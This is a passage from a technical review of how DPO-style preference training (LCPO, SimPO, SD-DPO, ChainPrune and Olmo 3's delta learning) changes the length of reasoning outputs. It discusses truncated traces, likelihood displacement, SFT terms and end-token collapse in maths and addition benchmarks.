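Plain DPO shortened MATH-500 outputs by a third with almost no loss of accuracy. LCPO halved them and solved three fewer of the 500 problems than DPO. SimPO's results look weak, possibly because its learning rate was a tenth of that used for DPO and LCPO, so 50 training steps may have hardly changed the model.

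LCPO works with the typical probability of a token in each trace. If $A$ is the trace's average log-probability per token, this is $p = e^{A}$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

(The published formula lacks the leading minus sign.) This loss is the preference part of an older method, ORPO, without ORPO's SFT term. Like SimPO, it averages over tokens and needs no reference model, but it multiplies the gradient for each trace by $1/(1-p)$. If $p_w$ is 0.80 and $p_l$ is 0.75, the factors are 5 and 4, so the rejected trace gets 0.8 times the weight of the chosen one. Reinforcement Distillation used the same ratio to prevent collapse. If the rejected trace is more predictable than the chosen one, as a repetitive trace might be, it gets the larger weight. Hong and colleagues don't report $p_w$ or $p_l$.

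The LCPO paper describes the method as needing no tuning, because the results barely changed when its weight was varied from 0.1 to 100. But this weight multiplies the whole loss, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels any such factor, so the test provides little evidence about LCPO in particular.

Their argument against an SFT term also contains a mistake. They calculate that the term is satisfied only when the typical token probability exceeds 99.3%, then apply that threshold to the probability of a whole 1,000-token trace. A trace whose tokens average 99.3% has a total probability of only about 0.09%, so the requirement is much looser than they suggest.

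Across six maths tests, LCPO shortened outputs by an average of 54% for the 7B model and 57% for the 1.5B model. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's average output fell from 13,411 tokens to 6,892, with a 2.7-point loss of accuracy. The 1.5B model's fell from 16,355 to 8,810, with no loss of accuracy. These averages include responses that ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Some of the reduction could come from fewer responses reaching that limit, but Hong and colleagues don't report how many outputs were unfinished.

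### Long traces that lost their endings

During training, Hong and colleagues limited each example to about 2,300 tokens. They don't discuss how this affected the pairs, but the effect was probably large. Each rejected trace was the longest of 16, so most would have lost their closing marker, final answer and end token. The chosen traces averaged 2,232 tokens, so many kept theirs. Training would then have raised the probability of stopping in the chosen traces, while few rejected traces had endings that could lower it.

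The limit also affects how to read another of their experiments, in which they trained the 7B model on problems of different difficulty.

| Problems used for training | Average chosen length | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 2,232 | 2,033 | 796 |
| Sometimes solved | 3,637 | 2,468 | 1,068 |
| Never solved | 3,681 | 3,130 | 1,364 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that output length scales with the length of the chosen traces. However, a typical chosen trace in the lower two rows is well over the limit and would have lost its ending, so the model also had fewer examples of stopping. Those two rows also have almost the same chosen length, yet outputs on MATH-500 were 27% longer after training on the unsolved problems. There were only 52 unsolved problems, so three passes gave 156 examples, fewer than half as many as in the other runs, and that model may have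 changed less as a result.

### Short-chosen DPO and the SFT term

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, used the same 7B model and drew their pairs from nearly 10,000 maths problems. One of their baselines follows a recipe from the developers of the Kimi models. The chosen trace is the shortest correct one, and the rejected trace is either correct and at least 1.5 times as long, or wrong and longer. They trained on these pairs with and without an SFT term. The token counts here cover only correct answers.

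| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.8% | 7,346 | 92.4% | 3,709 |
| DPO | 51.3% | 6,144 | 90.4% | 2,777 |
| DPO with SFT term | 55.8% | 6,077 | 92.8% | 2,373 |

Plain DPO shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy. To find out why, the team followed 1,000 pairs during training. In 75.4% of them, the chosen and rejected traces both lost probability, and in 21.2% both gained it. Only 3.4% changed as intended, with the chosen trace gaining probability and the rejected one losing it.

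The way the pairs were built makes likelihood displacement on this scale less surprising. The rejected trace is always longer, which tends to make its gradient larger. The same model also wrote both traces for the same problem, so their gradients probably overlap.

An SFT term counters this by adding weight to the chosen trace's gradient. If the term has weight $\lambda$, a small training step changes the chosen trace's log-probability by

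$$\eta\,\big[(\beta s + \lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2 - \beta s\; g_w \cdot g_l\big]$$

In the earlier numerical example, $\|g_w\|^2$ was 1 and the overlap was 1.2, so the chosen response lost probability. With the SFT term, it would gain probability once $\lambda$ exceeded a fifth of $\beta s$, while the rejected response would still lose probability. So a fairly small SFT term can be enough. Pan and colleagues don't repeat their count of rising and falling pairs after adding the term, so the evidence that the term worked is the improvement in accuracy and length.

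Hong and colleagues left out the SFT term because they thought it would hold back the shortening, but in this comparison adding the term made outputs shorter. They may not have needed it, since their runs lasted 50 steps, which gave the chosen traces less time to lose probability.

Plain DPO did the most damage on programming, which the training data didn't cover. The 7B model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 31.3% to 17.0%, and its correct solutions became half as long. The same recipe didn't change the 1.5B model's accuracy. Pan and colleagues don't say whether the 7B model's failed programs were wrong, cut off or missing.

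Counting tokens only in correct answers hides any response that never reached an answer. For MATH-500, though, Pan and colleagues also give averages over all responses, and from the two averages we can work out how long the wrong ones were. Before training, for example, it was

$$\frac{4{,}621 - 0.924 \times 3{,}709}{1 - 0.924} \approx 15{,}700 \text{ tokens}$$

After plain DPO, the same calculation gives an average of about 16,300 tokens for wrong responses. Preferring short traces had made correct responses 25% shorter, but wrong responses, which are the most likely to lack a final answer, were as long as before and slightly more common. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, up to half of the wrong responses could have been ones that never ended.

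SFT on the shortest correct traces cut wrong answers to about 10,900 tokens, and the full ChainPrune method cut them to about 8,900. ChainPrune merges equivalent steps from several sampled traces into a tree, picks a correct path that is short in both tokens and steps, and trains with DPO plus the SFT term. It scored 93.0% on MATH-500. The paper doesn't give an average length across all responses for the simpler pairs with the SFT term, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in wrong-answer length came from the SFT term and how much from ChainPrune's better pairs.

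### Does output length follow the chosen traces?

Pan and colleagues tested this by replacing the shortest chosen trace with the fifth or tenth shortest. Correct answers on MATH-500 then averaged 2,170 tokens with the shortest, 2,376 with the fifth shortest and 2,427 with the tenth. As expected, answers lengthened in the same order on all four maths tests. Answers were still 35% shorter than before training with the tenth-shortest traces, compared with 41% for the shortest, so most of the reduction didn't depend on finding the very shortest trace. Results for Marco-o1 v2 were less consistent, with shorter chosen traces helping it on instruction following but not on AIME.

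Pairs that favour short responses can also lengthen reasoning on problems unlike those in the data. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) filtered two general preference datasets for pairs in which the chosen response was both shorter and better, then trained Qwen3-8B on them with DPO. Reasoning on standard maths tests became 19.3% shorter, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 94.5% to 94.8%. But traces grew by 4.5% to 11,739 tokens on AIME 2024, and by 6.7% to 14,745 on AIME 2025. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points on each, which is one problem out of 30.

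The model evidently learned little about when to end a 12,000-token trace from training on responses of at most 2,048 tokens. The effect also varied with the type of prompt. When Zeng and colleagues applied the same recipe to a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning shrank from 1,378 to 376 tokens on harmful requests but grew from 398 to 546 on questions that the accompanying text didn't answer.

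The 19.3% figure warrants some caution. Qwen3-8B scored only 63.0% on MATH-500 before training, which is odd because it solved 60% of the much harder AIME 2025 problems in the same study. A tight output limit or a strict grader could explain the low score, and an output limit would also distort the lengths.

A method called DAST provides some evidence that training pairs can steer length in both directions. It gives each problem a token budget based on difficulty and penalises responses relative to that budget, with the aim of reserving longer reasoning for hard problems. When Hong and colleagues tested the published 7B model, its outputs were 35% shorter than the original model's on GSM8K but 15% longer on AIME 2024, which roughly fits that aim.

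### The same pairs at two learning rates

The clearest evidence against a simple link between the length of chosen responses and the length of outputs comes from a model that doesn't write long reasoning. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on text about a collection of stories and articles, then used DPO to help it recall what it had learned. In each pair, the chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected response was the model's own answer. For multiple-choice questions, chosen responses averaged 61 words and rejected ones 135, and the rejected response was longer in 98% of pairs.

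About two thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct. Ordinary DPO lowers their probability anyway, so much of what it teaches is style. The debiased version (SD-DPO) swaps the labels on these pairs, making the model's correct response the preferred one, and gives each of them a weight of

$$w = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the share of pairs whose rejected response is wrong. With $q$ at one third, $w$ is one half. One ordinary pair then pushes towards the short style with weight 1, two swapped pairs push back with weight ½ each, and the pushes cancel.

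The table also includes SamPO, which computes the DPO loss using the same number of randomly drawn tokens from each response. An answer counts as readable if the grader could extract a choice from it.

| Training | Average words | Median words | Readable answers | Over 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28 | 11 | 95.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 15 | 5 | 97.1% | 0.4% |
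| DPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 223 | 35 | 63.9% | not given |
| SamPO | 2 | 2 | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| SD-DPO, best checkpoint | 200 | 140 | 93.1% | 2.8% |
| SD-DPO, end of training | 382 | 150 | 93.4% | 14.0% |

At the lower learning rate, DPO made answers shorter. Yamamoto and Kawahara describe this as a move towards the short chosen template, but that doesn't quite fit the numbers. Before DPO, the model already wrote 28 words on the test questions, fewer than the 61 in a typical chosen response, and DPO reduced this to 15. The answers therefore moved further from the length of both the rejected and the chosen responses.

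Doubling the learning rate with the same pairs and loss reversed the effect. Answers averaged 223 words, and more than a third were unreadable. Accuracy was 47.0% among the readable answers, or about 30% overall if the unreadable ones count as wrong. A lower learning rate would have avoided the problem, though someone who saw only this run might blame the pairs.

On a second benchmark, which covers facts that change over time, a few very long answers made the Llama model's average length misleading. Chosen answers averaged 3 words and rejected ones 7. After DPO, the model's average rose from 6 words to 40, while its median fell from 4 to 3. Most answers got shorter, but 1.9% exceeded 1,000 words, and these account for at least 19 of the 40 words in that average. The same procedure reduced the average answer length of Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma model to 3 words.

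SD-DPO made answers much longer, even though its weights should cancel any preference for style. The cancellation holds only at the start of training, while the model still matches the reference model. The full loss also has an extra term that keeps the correct, longer responses from losing probability.

In preliminary runs, SD-DPO also left the model unable to stop, and most outputs repeated one sentence up to the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara trace this to the end token. Every chosen response ends with an answer line and then the end token, but most pairs are swapped, and training on those makes that ending less likely. When they left the end token out of the preference loss, the general collapse disappeared. This is more direct evidence than the correlation Lai and colleagues found in their therapy model, because changing how the end token was trained changed whether the model stopped.

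Their explanation is incomplete. The weights that cancel style should at first also cancel the pushes on the end token, so the imbalance must have developed during training. Even with the fix, 14% of outputs still ran to the length limit by the end of training, typically giving an answer in the first few lines and then repeating a sentence. In their experiments, the general collapse never occurred under ordinary DPO, so the result applies most directly to training that penalises properly finished answers.

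### Strong against weak: the preference stage of Olmo 3

DPO is a standard stage in Olmo 3 Think's training, between SFT and reinforcement learning. In each preference pair, the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, regardless of which is longer. This is called delta learning, because the model is supposed to learn from the difference between the two responses. The chosen response therefore doesn't have to be better than what the model can already write.

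This can work because the DPO gradient subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's. Features shared by the two Qwen models' responses partly cancel, leaving what the larger model does differently. SFT instead trains the model to copy everything in the trace. This difference could explain why Qwen3-32B's traces helped this model in DPO but not in further SFT.

One difference may be the ability to finish. Even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models sometimes never close their reasoning, so the 0.6-billion-parameter model probably fails to do so at least as often. If the Olmo team kept such traces as rejected responses, the pairs trained Olmo 3 directly against endless reasoning, without anyone having to look for loops.

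DPO improved Olmo 3 Think on contest maths and coding, while its IFEval score fell slightly. Answers left inside the trace get no credit in these evaluations, so the scores rule out a collapse like the one in Marco-o1 v2. But they don't show whether traces became longer or how many wrong answers were unfinished.

### Unfinished sums in Olmo 3 Instruct

The same team trained a sister model, Olmo 3 Instruct, to be less wordy. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared its 7B checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint answered 384 addition problems twice, once with only the answer and once with step-by-step reasoning. This table counts the problems for which both responses finished within 2,048 tokens.

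| Size of the numbers | Problems | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 128 | 128 | 127 | 128 |
| 4 digits | 128 | 128 | 106 | 100 |
| 6 digits | 128 | 127 | 79 | 63 |
| Total | 384 | 383 | 312 | 291 |

After SFT, the model finished almost all its responses. After DPO, it left at least one response unfinished on 71 more problems, nearly all with longer numbers. This change is too large to be explained by chance, and the problems didn't need a higher output limit, since the SFT model had finished them within the same one. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of fully finished problems again, whereas in the Cantonese and Jais models it came with fewer runaway outputs.

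The table doesn't show which of the two responses failed, but another part of the study suggests it was the step-by-step one. Dalton selected 124 problems with four or six digits for which the final model had written a usable step-by-step solution, meaning one that ended by itself with a readable answer and clearly separated steps. The SFT model produced usable solutions to 121 of them and the DPO model to 79.

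It is harder to say whether the DPO model would have finished eventually. As the token budget rose to 2,048, it finished and correctly solved somewhat more problems, so some of its unfinished responses may only have needed more tokens. The final model sometimes failed to stop even with very large budgets, but Dalton doesn't report the same test for the DPO checkpoint.

The counts also can't show that the DPO loss was responsible. The Olmo team changed the training data along with the loss at each stage, so, as Dalton warns, comparing checkpoints doesn't separate the two. The preference data may simply have contained longer worked solutions. The counts don't carry over to Olmo 3 Think either, because it has its own training data and far more room to answer. Dalton left Think out of the study because its outputs grew too quickly with the number of digits.
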